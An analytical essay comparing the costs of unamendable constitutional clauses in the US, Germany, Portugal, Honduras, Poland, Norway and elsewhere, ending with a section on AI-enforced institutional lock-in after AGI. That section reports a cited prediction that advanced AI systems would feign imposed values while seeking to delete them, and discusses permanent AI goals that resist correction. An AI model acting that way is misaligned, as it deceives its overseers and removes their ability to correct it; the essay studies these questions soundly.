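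On the other side, two institutes that usually disagree, one close to employers and the other to trade unions, jointly estimated in 2024 that Germany needed about 600 billion euros of extra public investment over ten years. They called for more borrowing to pay for it. The debt brake caused only part of this need. Governments could have raised taxes or cut other spending, and local authorities were already letting their roads and schools wear out in the early 2000s, before the rule existed. Even so, the estimate works out at 60 billion euros a year, four times what the rule allowed the federal government to borrow.

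Judges had little room to adapt the number. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The dispute over how to fill the gap helped break up the governing coalition a year later.

In March 2025, with American support for Europe's defence in doubt, parliament relaxed the rule. It exempted defence and related spending above 1 per cent of output, created a fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate protection, and let the states together borrow up to 0.35 per cent of output. The outgoing Bundestag, the lower chamber, passed the amendment by 513 votes to 207, a week before the newly elected Bundestag first met. There, the parties that supported the amendment held 413 of the 630 seats, seven short of two thirds. They might have won over the Left, but that party opposed the military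 spending.

Germany therefore came close to being stuck with a limit that most of its politicians no longer wanted. If the drafters of 2009 had made it unamendable, parliament would have needed either a new constitution or a strained reading of the 0.35 percent limit. Future taxpayers will pay interest on the debt the amendment allows, and governments may spend some of it badly, but an elected parliament was able to decide that the risk was worth taking.

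### Adaptable wording or a lack of hard tests

One explanation for the low cost of the German and Norwegian clauses is that judges and politicians can adapt general wording to new circumstances. The other is that nobody powerful has seriously tried to do what the clauses forbid. Rulings on amendments in Germany and two other countries with broadly worded clauses help to separate the two:

| Country and year of ruling | What the amendment did | Principle at issue | Result |
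|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1970 | Allowed secret surveillance without a court appeal | Dignity and the rule of law | Upheld |
| Germany, 1996 | Sharply restricted the right to asylum | Dignity | Upheld |
| Germany, 2004 | Allowed police to bug homes | Dignity | Upheld, with strict limits |
| Turkey, 2008 | Opened universities to women wearing headscarves | Secularism | Struck down |
| Czech Republic, 2009 | Cut short parliament's term to hold an early election | The democratic rule of law | Struck down |

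The Turkish and Czech rulings show that general wording alone does not keep a clause from imposing a heavy burden. In Turkey, 411 of the 550 deputies had voted for the amendment, and the burden fell on the women whom universities excluded. The Czech court cancelled an election about a month before it was due, although the main parties had agreed on it. A general principle gives judges the power to decide how heavy the clause's burden will be. German judges have mostly used that power with restraint when reviewing amendments, but less so in the Lisbon judgment and the abortion cases.

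The lack of hard tests is also part of the explanation. Amending the Basic Law usually requires agreement between rival parties that all support democracy, and they have never tried to abolish elections or the courts. A party that wanted to might start by packing the Constitutional Court, which enforces Article 79(3). For 75 years, a simple majority could have done this, because most of the rules on the Court's size and judges' terms were in ordinary law. In December 2024 parliament moved several of these rules into the Basic Law, but the rule that new judges need a two-thirds majority is still in ordinary law.

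Norway's clause has caused few problems almost entirely because it is untested. No court has ever had to decide what the constitution's spirit forbids. In Germany, adaptation has mattered more. The surveillance amendments brought a principle into real conflict with what a large majority wanted, and the court found a way to keep most of both. But those amendments only limited rights, so they are weak evidence of how the clause would hold up against a majority that wanted to end democracy, or how much harm it would do if most Germans wanted a European federation.

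The disadvantage of an adaptable guarantee is that people who rely on it cannot be sure what it covers. In 1949 the drafters of the Basic Law, some of whom had fled the Nazis, gave everyone suffering political persecution a right to asylum, with no exceptions. About 438,000 people applied in 1992. The following year parliament excluded anyone who arrived through a safe country, a category that came to include every country on Germany's land border. The court upheld the change in 1996 and added that parliament could abolish the right altogether without violating Article 79(3). The ruling spared Germany from having to keep a burdensome promise, much as the Brazilian court's pension ruling did for Brazil, but it also meant that two thirds of parliament could remove refugees' right to asylum.

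## What made entrenched clauses costly or cheap

Entrenched general principles did little harm in Norway and somewhat more in Germany, while specific rules enforced by a foreign power did great harm in Poland. The other cases fall between Norway and Poland, and no single feature separates the more harmful clauses from the less harmful ones. The last column of the table below gives the time from the year in the first column to the first serious harm.

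| Rule | What it fixed | What drifted | Main cost | Who paid | Escape route | Years until serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, 1789 | Equal votes for every state | State populations; the number of small states | Policies forgone | Residents of large states; enslaved people until 1865 | A state's consent, never given | 57 |
| Illinois, 1970 | Pension benefits | Inflation; unpaid contributions | Direct expense | Taxpayers; staff hired since 2011 | Amendment, never tried for cuts; buyouts | 40 |
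| Brazil, 1988 | Individual rights | Pension spending | Litigation; some savings forgone | Taxpayers, then retired officials | Narrow reading, 2004 | Little harm; main test after 16 |
| Portugal, 1976 | Collective ownership | Party opinion; European integration | Policies forgone | Taxpayers and investors | Narrow readings; deletion, 1989 | 4 |
| Honduras, 1982 | One term per president | Presidents' ambitions; control of the court | Breakdown | Protesters; the wider economy | Court ruling, 2015 | 27 |
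| Poland, 1768 | The veto; elected kings; nobles' privileges | The neighbours' power | Breakdown | The whole country | New constitution, 1791, ended by invasion | 0 |
| Norway, 1814 | The constitution's "spirit" | Religion; the crown's power | Almost none | Hardly anyone | Non-enforcement | None in 212 |
| Germany, 1949 | Dignity, democracy, federalism | Opinion on abortion; European integration | Policies forgone | Women seeking abortions; supporters of a federal Europe | Flexible rulings; Article 146, unused | 26 |
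| German debt brake, 2009 | A borrowing limit | Defence and investment needs | Policies forgone | Users of public services | Amendment, 2025 | 14 |

The dates in the last column are partly a matter of judgment. For the Senate, the harm starts in 1846, when the House first voted to keep slavery out of land taken from Mexico. For Illinois, it starts in 2010, when legislators cut benefits for future employees. By these dates, four of the seven rules that did serious harm took more than 25 years to do it, so a clause that has caused no trouble for a decade may not have been in force long enough for harm to appear.

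### Fixed rules and general principles

Judges can adapt a general principle to new circumstances more easily than a fixed number. Six of the nine rules fixed an institution, a benefit or a number, and all six did serious harm, though economists still argue about the debt brake. Of the three that protected general principles, Norway's did almost no harm and Brazil's did little.

Germany's clause fits less well, because the Constitutional Court's reading of human dignity has restricted abortion law for half a century. Courts in Turkey and the Czech Republic also used broad principles to strike down amendments that large majorities wanted. Calling something a principle is not enough either, since Portugal's list protected the "principle" of collective ownership, which in practice meant one party's programme.

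France is an exception on the other side. It has protected a specific institution, the republic, for most of the time since 1884. It is hard to find anyone this has harmed, because a precise rule does harm when people come to want what it forbids, and few French people have wanted a king.

General principles also appear to have low costs partly because they guaranteed less, as retired officials in Brazil and asylum seekers in Germany found. The pattern is probably real, but the evidence is thin. No court has ever applied Norway's clause, so the only evidence that flexible judges keep costs down comes from Brazil and part of Germany's record.

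### Exposure to population, prices and politics

The Senate is the clearest example of exposure to population change, since the northern states had outgrown the southern ones by 1846. Illinois tied its pensions to a fixed percentage, which exposed them to inflation, but underpayment added far more to the debt. Brazil was exposed to the growing cost of its pensions.

The entrenched clauses in Portugal, Honduras and Germany were exposed mainly to political change. Portugal's Socialists changed their minds, Honduras elected a president whose opponents did not trust him to leave office, and German politicians lost confidence in American protection.

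Two cases do not fit the pattern of clauses becoming harmful as circumstances change. Poland's laws were harmful from the start, because the Russian ambassador had sponsored them to keep the country weak. Norway has changed enormously since 1814, but its clause has done almost no harm.

Exposure to changes in population and prices is still the guide drafters can use with most confidence, because they can calculate in advance what a fixed sum or a fixed number of seats will do under different assumptions. Exposure to political change is much less useful, because almost any failure looks like a change of political alignment afterwards, and nobody in Lisbon in 1976 could have calculated when the Socialists would accept privatisation.

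### Lawful exits

Entrenched rules did less harm in Portugal and Brazil, and in the case of Germany's debt brake, because politicians found a workable way out of them. The Poles tried to get out of theirs by adopting a new constitution, but Russia would not accept it. These cases suggest that a way out limits the harm if people can use it.

Illinois and the Senate show why that condition matters. Illinois voters may amend the pension clause and a state may give up its equal vote, yet both rules have caused serious problems. Each state that gains from the Senate rule can block its repeal. People who gain from the Illinois clause can only campaign against a change, but legislators have never put one to the voters. Honduras fits poorly for another reason, which is that Zelaya lacked the votes for an ordinary amendment, so a lawful exit would not have helped him. Norway has hardly needed a lawful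 exit, and nobody has used Germany's Article 146, so it has given no relief.

In *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, Garoupa and Botelho (2021) studied 37 countries in and around the European Union and found no evidence that those that make some matters unamendable leave the rest easier to change. Germany and Portugal scored high on both unamendable content and the difficulty of the amendment procedure. Some of the costs in those countries may therefore come from the general procedure rather than from the unamendable clause.

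An unamendable rule can also be too easy to escape. El Salvador's constitution made the alternation of presidents unamendable, but on 31 July 2025 the legislature both approved and ratified unlimited re-election without debate, according to La Opinión's *Pese a críticas, Nayib Bukele defiende reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2026). Radio Universidad de Chile's *Bukele consigue luz verde para su reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2025) reports that the votes came from the 57 governing-party deputies in a chamber of 60. President Nayib Bukele, already serving a second consecutive term that the constitution had prohibited, is now his party's candidate for 2027. He replies to critics that Salvadorans freely elected the supermajority that made the change, and he did win about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024.

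Until January 2025, though, El Salvador required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, and the deputies removed that safeguard first. Rogers and Bisarya argue in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding* that drafters should stop one-time majorities from changing the minimum that a competitive democracy needs. El Salvador supports their case for delay better than it supports permanence, since it already had a permanent clause, which did not help.

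### Enforcers who gain from the rule

Russia gained from Poland's weakness and enforced the rules that caused it. In the United States, small states gain from equal votes in the Senate and can veto any change to that rule. In Honduras, Zelaya's opponents invoked the ban on re-election, and one of them took his place as president.

The best evidence comes from countries where the rule stayed the same and the enforcer changed, because comparisons within one country are more reliable than comparisons between places as different as Norway and eighteenth-century Poland. Portugal's constitutional court allowed the private banks that the Council of the Revolution had blocked, although Article 83 had not changed. In Honduras, new justices set aside a ban that their predecessors had helped to enforce. Germany's Christian Democrats went to court to enforce the debt brake while they were in opposition,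 then voted to relax it when they were about to govern.

Brazil is the main exception. Its justices could expect public pensions themselves, but a majority still upheld the contribution. The Illinois justices had only an indirect interest in their ruling, and they had good legal reasons for it in the text. Norway fits the pattern, since nobody enforces its clause and nobody would gain much from doing so.

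German judges gain authority from Article 79(3), though no money. *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Tommasini, 2024) describes how courts in Colombia, India and Malaysia acquired the power to review amendments. They claimed it when politicians were too divided to retaliate, in cases with low stakes, or in rulings that gave the government what it wanted. The German court's surveillance and Lisbon judgments look similar, because the government mostly got its way while the court set limits for the future. Judges can therefore gain from a rule without enforcing it harshly.

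This explanation is the best supported of the four for why some rules survive, but it is less reliable for explaining their cost. In Honduras, for example, the people who gained from ending enforcement removed a useful limit on presidents.

### Short rules with a long reach

Article V protects equal suffrage in 15 words, and the Illinois pension clause has 40. Portugal's list names fifteen matters, and Garoupa and Botelho call its present version the longest unamendable clause in the world. Parliament needed to rewrite or delete only three of the fifteen items in 1989, and the other twelve have caused little trouble.

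An entrenched clause's cost depends more on how many decisions it affects than on its length. The Senate clause affects every federal law, since each must pass the Senate, and the Illinois clause covers every public pension in the state. Norway's clause is about as short but has cost almost nothing. The finding that brevity does not guarantee a low cost is one of the safer ones, because a few counterexamples are enough to establish it. They do not show that brevity has no effect.

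### Clauses that nobody writes about

Scholars study Portugal and Honduras because something went wrong there. The constitutions of Norway, Germany, Brazil, Portugal and Honduras are only five of the 212 since 1789 known to have had an unamendable clause, and many of the others were never tested.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose 20 out of 200 clauses prove costly, and scholars write about 80 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the rest. Their books will describe 16 costly clauses and nine others, making the share of costly clauses look like 64 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. The bias also affects the comparison between specific rules and principles. Many of the clauses that have not proved costly protect the republican form of government, which is a specific institution, so leaving them out makes specific rules look worse than they are.

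One remedy is to choose clauses by their wording before checking what happened to them. ConstitutionNet names Honduras, El Salvador, Niger and Mauritania as countries that protected presidential term limits from amendment. Presidents evaded the limit in the first three. But Mauritania's president, Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, a general who had seized power in 2008, told his supporters in January 2019 to stop campaigning for a third term and left office that year. Niger restored its limit after its 2010 coup, and President Mahamadou Issoufou obeyed it in 2021. Four countries are a very small sample, but their record is less bleak than Honduras's alone.

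An unamendable clause may do harm even if nobody has tried to amend it, so a study that looks only at attempted amendments can miss that harm. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* cites a count of 27 party bans in Turkey between 1961 and 2019. The courts acted against Kurdish parties in the name of territorial integrity and against Islamist parties in the name of secularism, both of which the constitution makes unamendable.

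### A broader sample of court decisions

*Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, by the political scientist Michael Hein, analyses a larger body of evidence: 153 decisions by European constitutional and supreme courts between 1945 and 2016 on whether amendments were lawful. These include rulings that let amendments stand, which rarely become famous.

Courts mostly showed restraint, but Hein judges that when they did strike down an amendment, they usually harmed democratic self-government instead of protecting it. Three conditions mainly explain the difference: how democratic the country was, how much politicians controlled judicial appointments, and how fragmented the party system was. Hein also considered the content of the cases, but it is not one of the three. This supports the view that the enforcer matters a great deal, though the content of a case is not the same as whether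 a clause is a fixed rule or a general principle.

Hein calls entrenchment clauses a catalyst because they gave claimants and judges an opportunity to review amendments. His separate paper, *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, analyses 114 decisions. In 28 of them, mostly in central and eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990, courts cited an entrenchment clause to strike down amendments. Only about a third of those rulings, or roughly nine, helped protect something essential such as democracy or the rule of law. Hein concludes that the clauses are not an effective defence of democracy.

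That conclusion goes further than a set of court decisions can support. Hein counts every ruling equally, although saving one election could matter more than blocking several reforms. His definition also includes clauses that make amendment harder but not impossible, so the results are not specific to permanent rules.

Many of the relevant events never led to a court case over an amendment. Portugal's parliament deleted collective ownership from its list of unamendable principles without a court ruling on whether it could. The German abortion rulings concerned ordinary laws. If Tommasini is right that judges choose when to intervene, the restraint in Hein's sample may reflect caution about politicians' reactions as much as mild clauses. So although the 153 decisions are good evidence of how European judges behave once a case arrives, they are weak evidence of the total burden a clause imposes.

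### Abuses that nobody attempted

Collections of rulings omit amendments that politicians never propose because they expect to fail. Presidential term limits offer a partial way to estimate the benefits of this deterrence, because every president who reaches the limit must either leave or try to stay.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys the methods presidents have used since 2000 to stay in office past the end of their term. It covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. In an article quoted by Democracy Chronicles' *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints*, the researchers say that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two thirds of those succeeded. Roughly two in nine therefore stayed.

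Any benefit of term limits that the survey does not show would be among those six. Some were unpopular or tired and would have left anyway, but others probably left because everyone expected them to. The survey cannot separate the two groups, so term limits may have caused as many as seven in nine presidents to leave office, or far fewer.

Permanent wording deserves little of this credit. Attempts to amend the limit failed 40 per cent of the time, while attempts to have judges remove it failed only once. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts more often approved a president's plan to stay in office than stopped it, and suggest that broad resistance movements may work better. Dixon and Landau cite an argument by Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg that the two-term limit and the difficulty of amending it closed off one route to authoritarian rule in the United States. That limit can be amended, but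 only through Article V, the same procedure that has led Americans to use so many workarounds.

Even a large benefit could be invisible in the statistics. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of a clause, $D$ the damage from a collapse of democracy, and $\Delta p$ the reduction in the yearly chance of collapse. The clause pays for itself if

$$\Delta p > \frac{c}{D}$$

Suppose an entrenched clause costs 0.1 per cent of national income a year and a collapse would cost 50 per cent of a year's income. To break even, the clause needs to reduce the annual risk of collapse by only 0.2 percentage points, or one collapse in 500 years. If fifty countries without such a clause each faced a 2 per cent annual risk, they would suffer about 70 collapses in 70 years, give or take about eight by chance. With the clause they would suffer about seven fewer, a difference a researcher could easily mistake for luck.

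A clause may therefore be useful even if nobody can point to an abuse it prevented. But the same argument could be used to defend almost any rule, so it needs independent support, such as a known group with the motive and means to commit the abuse, and judges or citizens able to stop it. Seventeenth-century defenders of the Polish veto could name the group they feared, the royal court, but the veto was still a bad remedy.

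## How far the record applies to rules enforced by advanced AI

The people who enforced the rules in the historical cases grew old, lost elections and changed their minds, which often limited the harm from the rules. After AGI, governments could have AI systems enforce a permanent guarantee instead. Some researchers think that such systems could keep a rule in force for far longer than any state has lasted.

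### The case for very long-lived institutions

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They do not predict that anyone will build one. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and enough investment to make the institution stable. For the longest lifespans, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and arm it.

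Such an institution first has to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought, so later readers have to guess the rest. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be software copies of human brains, if those become possible, or AI systems that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of a stored mind, explain the situation and follow its judgment.

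Stored data can decay, but digital error correction makes lasting damage very unlikely. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If there are $n$ copies, an odd number, and each independently has a chance $p$ of getting a particular bit wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, three copies reduce the chance of error to about 3 in 10,000, five copies to 1 in 100,000, and eleven copies to less than 1 in 2 billion. The copies have to fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different places. Adding copies does not correct an error they all share, such as a flaw in the original design.

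AI enforcers would also have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. Researchers call this value drift, which is different from the changes in circumstances that make a fixed rule costly. To prevent it, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and give several copies the same evidence in different orders to check whether they reach the same conclusions. If an argument kept changing the systems' conclusions, the institution could block their access to it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress.

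AI enforcers would not rebel if their makers had given them the right goals. Coups usually succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and AI systems could replace them. AI enforcers also would not age, though this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years.

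Finally, a dominant institution would face no rival states. It would have the resources to watch anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction or a competing power. The authors' main exception is an encounter with an alien civilisation, probably billions of years away.

They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure about value drift and about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so through complete stagnation. This is a warning about the downsides of permanence, since the surest way to keep a rule forever is to prevent the changes that would make people want to drop it.

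### From temporary power to permanent rules

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a dominant power could use AGI to enforce its constitution. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution, put that AGI in charge of military and police robots, and reload the original AGI to check later versions. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, without a world government, if each could verify that the other's AI systems were loyal to the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because no other state would compete with that government.

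MacAskill also argues that a government could gain permanent control in stages. If it secured power for 10 years, it might use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of never losing control is about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, only 35 per cent of such governments survive ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and all of them eventually fail. The argument therefore depends on the risk falling quickly, but the risk of a constitution ending has fallen only slowly with age.

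Governments might have good reasons to bind themselves early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant, with the winner controlling 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble the same as a certain $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1} = 100$ units. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each 5,000. But a country that put its chance of winning above about 92 per cent would refuse an even split, so waiting until everyone understands more could make agreement impossible.

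### Doubts about the argument

Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, but later conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided much of the missing analysis, but nobody has yet built an AI system with the stability it describes.

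Alignment is the largest gap. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that AI systems help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. If each generation has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so, the guarantee has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 generations ($0.999^{1000}$). An institution could avoid this risk by keeping its old systems, but it would then have to stop anyone else from building better ones. The paper also notes that making a system's goals permanent conflicts with the common safety measure of keeping the ability to correct them.

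*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, predicting that advanced AI systems would pretend to hold values that people forced on them while looking for ways to delete those values. On this view, AI systems will keep only values they endorse. That may be true of systems that value their own autonomy, but developers could try to build enforcers that don't. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem, because it could use AI of roughly human ability, test it at great expense, and prevent competition from less reliable systems.

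Competition is a stronger objection if no single power is dominant. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, asked whether several permanent institutions with conflicting values would undergo natural selection. One answer, from MacAskill's paper, is that each institution could keep what it already has if defence is much easier than attack. But nobody knows whether future weapons will favour defenders.

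Political scientists offer a different explanation, which is that rules last when the main parties gain from keeping them, because the bargain then enforces itself. *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England after 1688, when the king kept to new limits partly because Parliament agreed to fund the state. AI enforcement could hold people to a bargain after they had stopped gaining from it. But powerful people would still have to agree to install the AI, and would probably try to keep a way to switch it off.

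MacAskill thinks societies tend to be flexible early on and rigid later, a claim that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* calls contentious. Norway and Portugal do not fit that pattern well. Norway admitted Jews 37 years after its constitution barred them, and loosened its ties with the Lutheran church much later. Portugal's ban on reversing nationalisations lasted only 13 years.

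*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls MacAskill's arguments "surprisingly robust" but suggests that many of the measures he proposes would have little effect. MacAskill is not confident that lasting lock-in will happen, though he and Assadi consider some form of it very likely this century (*Against Maxipok*, 2026).

The claim about millions of years depends on untested technology, but a much weaker claim is enough to increase the harm a permanent guarantee could do. If AI systems could hold a country to its founders' meaning for just one century, most of the ways countries escaped such rules in the historical cases would have been unavailable.

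### Reinterpretation and the founders' ghosts

Judges in Brazil, Germany and Portugal made unamendable rules less harmful by reading them narrowly. They could do this partly because the founders were not there to object. Courts also change as new judges arrive, and judges who live under a rule can see how it affects their society.

An AI that applied the founders' intentions would adapt less than courts do. It would know more about those intentions, so it would find fewer gaps to fill with present-day values. It would not retire. Regular resets would stop it from learning gradually from a long series of cases, as courts do. The tests for value drift would also make it conservative. In one test that Finnveden and his co-authors describe, a less informed copy is given a fair summary of what a more informed copy wants. If the less informed copy is sure that the other has broken a rule it never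 wanted broken, the institution treats the more informed copy as compromised. A conclusion that would have shocked the founders could fail this test even if it was right.

Madison's career shows what a reset could lose. In 1791 he argued in Congress that the Constitution did not allow a national bank. Hamilton, who had proposed the bank, argued that it did. As president, Madison signed a law creating a second national bank in 1816, because he had come to accept that years of practice and public approval had settled the question. A copy of Madison from 1791 would have kept calling the bank unconstitutional. MacAskill's two ghosts would also have disagreed, so the institution would have needed a rule for choosing between them.

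Founders could allow more flexibility by telling the AI to apply a principle as well-informed people of the time would understand it, or to follow a later democratic vote. Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution might do well to resist every change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as those that come from voting or moral reflection. But the AI would then adapt only as far as the founders had thought to allow, whereas a court can sometimes adapt a rule in ways its founders would have rejected.

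Enforcing what founders intended could still work better than enforcing their literal words. If founders promised a fixed sum to keep people out of poverty, an AI that understood their purpose could raise the sum as prices rose. The AI would also be harder to persuade that a promise meant less than the founders intended, which would have helped retired officials in Brazil and asylum seekers in Germany.

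### Other escape routes under AI enforcement

The easiest way around an unamendable rule has been not to enforce it. An AI with the "spirit" of Norway's constitution as its goal might have blocked the move to parliamentary government, since it would not share a politician's reasons for leaving an awkward clause unenforced. The Honduran Congress replaced unhelpful enforcers when it dismissed four justices, but a government could not easily replace an AI enforcer. AI enforcement would therefore protect good term limits and bad economic rules equally firmly.

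Portugal's double amendment relied on a gap in the wording. An AI that applied the text literally might allow the same manoeuvre, but one that applied the founders' intentions would probably block it. Drafters with AI help would also be more likely to notice and close such a gap.

On Roznai's theory, people who cannot amend a rule can always replace the constitution. But a new constitution takes effect only if officials, police and soldiers obey it. If AI systems did those jobs and kept enforcing the old rules, even a unanimous vote for a new constitution would have no effect. Russia similarly resisted Poland's new constitution in 1792, but Poland had been able to adopt it while Russia was busy with another war. An AI enforcer with enough copies might never be too busy to intervene. People could still replace the constitution if the founders had instructed the AI to recognise a new one, just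 as Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows for its own replacement.

Defeat from outside has ended some of the worst attempts at permanence. Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, until Germany lost the Second World War. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and strong defences could prevent such a defeat even in a world of many states. Peaceful influence from abroad would fade too. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier people elsewhere. Portugal's politicians dropped the economic clauses in their constitution partly because they wanted a place in the European market. Under a global rule, there would be no such alternative to join.

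Founders would therefore have to provide ways out of the rules themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends temporary commitments, citing Intelsat, an international satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought notes that a drawback of fixed terms is that a country that has grown stronger by the renewal date can demand a better deal.

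Its 2026 paper also suggests letting a future AI model cancel an agreement that was clearly unwise given what people could have known when they signed it. That would help with careless drafting, but not with much of the drift in the historical cases. A rule can be sensible when people adopt it and become harmful later because the world changes, in which case there was no original mistake to correct.

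An AI can also protect a procedure for changing the rules as firmly as it can prevent change. An AI that enforced El Salvador's two-legislature rule for amendments could have stopped the governing party from rushing through unlimited re-election, while leaving later voters free to change the constitution slowly.

### Why the costs could be higher

Technology and society might change much faster after AGI. Equal votes in the Senate took 57 years to do serious harm, and the Illinois pension clause took 40. If the relevant changes happened ten times as fast, the same problems would appear after about six years and four years, respectively. MacAskill therefore suggests that some laws could expire after AI systems have done a set amount of computing, rather than after a set number of years.

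A rule that lasts longer also has more time to do harm. With a constant yearly net cost $c$ and a constant yearly chance $h$ that the rule ends, the expected total cost is roughly

$$C = \frac{c}{h}$$

A rule with a net cost of 0.1 per cent of national income a year would cost, on average, about 3 per cent of one year's income in total if it faced the average constitution's risk of ending, about 3.3 per cent a year. If AI enforcement reduced that risk to 0.01 per cent a year, the total would be ten years' income. The benefits of a good rule would add up in the same way, so the longer a rule is likely to last, the more important it is to get it right.

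AI enforcement would also change the kinds of harm an unamendable rule causes. Fewer people could evade the rule or overthrow the government over it. But evasion and overthrow were often how societies limited the harm, and without them the government would have to give up any policy the rule forbade, however valuable it became. Protecting the enforcer would also require surveillance, a harm that an ordinary constitutional clause does not cause. If the enforcer also stopped AI systems from exploring certain ideas, nobody could estimate the value of what they might have found.

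People may also write the rules in a hurry. *Carving up the future* compares decisions about AI with the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world. They signed it 15 months after Christopher Columbus returned from his first voyage, before anyone had mapped the Americas. The treaty is why Brazilians speak Portuguese, but weak enforcement limited its effects. Portuguese settlers moved far west of the dividing line, and the two crowns abandoned it in 1750. AI enforcers could have held both countries to the original line.

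The people under the rule may change too. One participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* expects self-modification and evolutionary pressure to make future humans very different from us. A promise based on present-day needs might suit them badly. Governments might instead design new people, or AI citizens, to approve of the rule. Complaints would then stop even if the rule still did harm, and later researchers would lose their best evidence of that harm.

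### Why the costs could be lower

Greater wealth would make many promises easier to keep. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very rich society might find stability more attractive, since it could pay for enforcement and still give everyone on Earth a high standard of living. But wealth helps mainly with promises of goods or money. Economic growth would not give Californians more senators, and it could make a ban on a useful kind of AI more expensive.

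Better forecasting would help drafters see how a rule might fail, because they could test it against thousands of combinations of prices, populations and election results before agreeing to it. An AI could have warned Illinois that a fixed 3 per cent annual pension increase would exceed inflation in some decades and fall short in others. But lack of foresight was only part of the problem in the historical cases. Madison foresaw the trouble with equal Senate votes, and state commissions had long warned about Illinois's pensions. Politicians went ahead because they needed the small states' agreement, or because somebody else would pay later, and better forecasts would not remove those motives.

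Advanced AI could make it much easier to compensate those who lose from a rule change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely, so Congress could offer to pay Wyoming for giving up its equal Senate vote, and no later majority could cancel the payment. The last states to agree could still hold out, and the payment would be another permanent promise exposed to drift. Some rules, such as a ban on torture, should not be for sale, because a government could pressure the people they protect into selling.

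Drift may also slow down. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that values and institutions change largely because technology, the economy and population do, and that all three will change much more slowly once the rapid growth after AGI has ended. If so, a rule that still works well at that point may do little harm for a very long time. But a rule that has already become harmful would go on doing the same harm, since new developments that might end it would be unlikely.

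### What history cannot measure

Apart from Poland's laws of 1768, the case studies cover about 240 years of human government. A million years is about 4,000 times as long. Even the Senate clause, in force since 1789, is weak evidence about whether a rule could last a million years. A clause with a 1.25 per cent chance of ending each year would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving from 1789 to today, so one survivor can't rule out risks of around 1 per cent a year. At 1.25 per cent, half of all such clauses would be gone within 55 years. Researchers also study the Senate clause partly because it survived, which makes its age even weaker evidence.

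The larger problem is that the record of a rule's harm ends when people escape the rule. Portugal's ban on reversing nationalisations lasted until 1989, so nobody knows how much harm it would have done by 2026. Germany relaxed its debt brake when defence became urgent. Nobody knows how much harm would have come from keeping the constitutions that collapsed. If people tend to abandon rules as the harm grows, historians will mostly observe the years when it was smaller.

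Suppose a rule's yearly cost starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per cent of national income each year. Voters get rid of the rule after ten years, when it costs 1 per cent a year, and historians record an average of 0.5 per cent. If an AI had enforced the same rule for 50 years and voters could not get rid of it, the yearly cost would have reached 5 per cent and the average would have been 2.5 per cent. The historical average would be accurate for the ten years it covered, but only a fifth of the average over the 50 years of AI enforcement.

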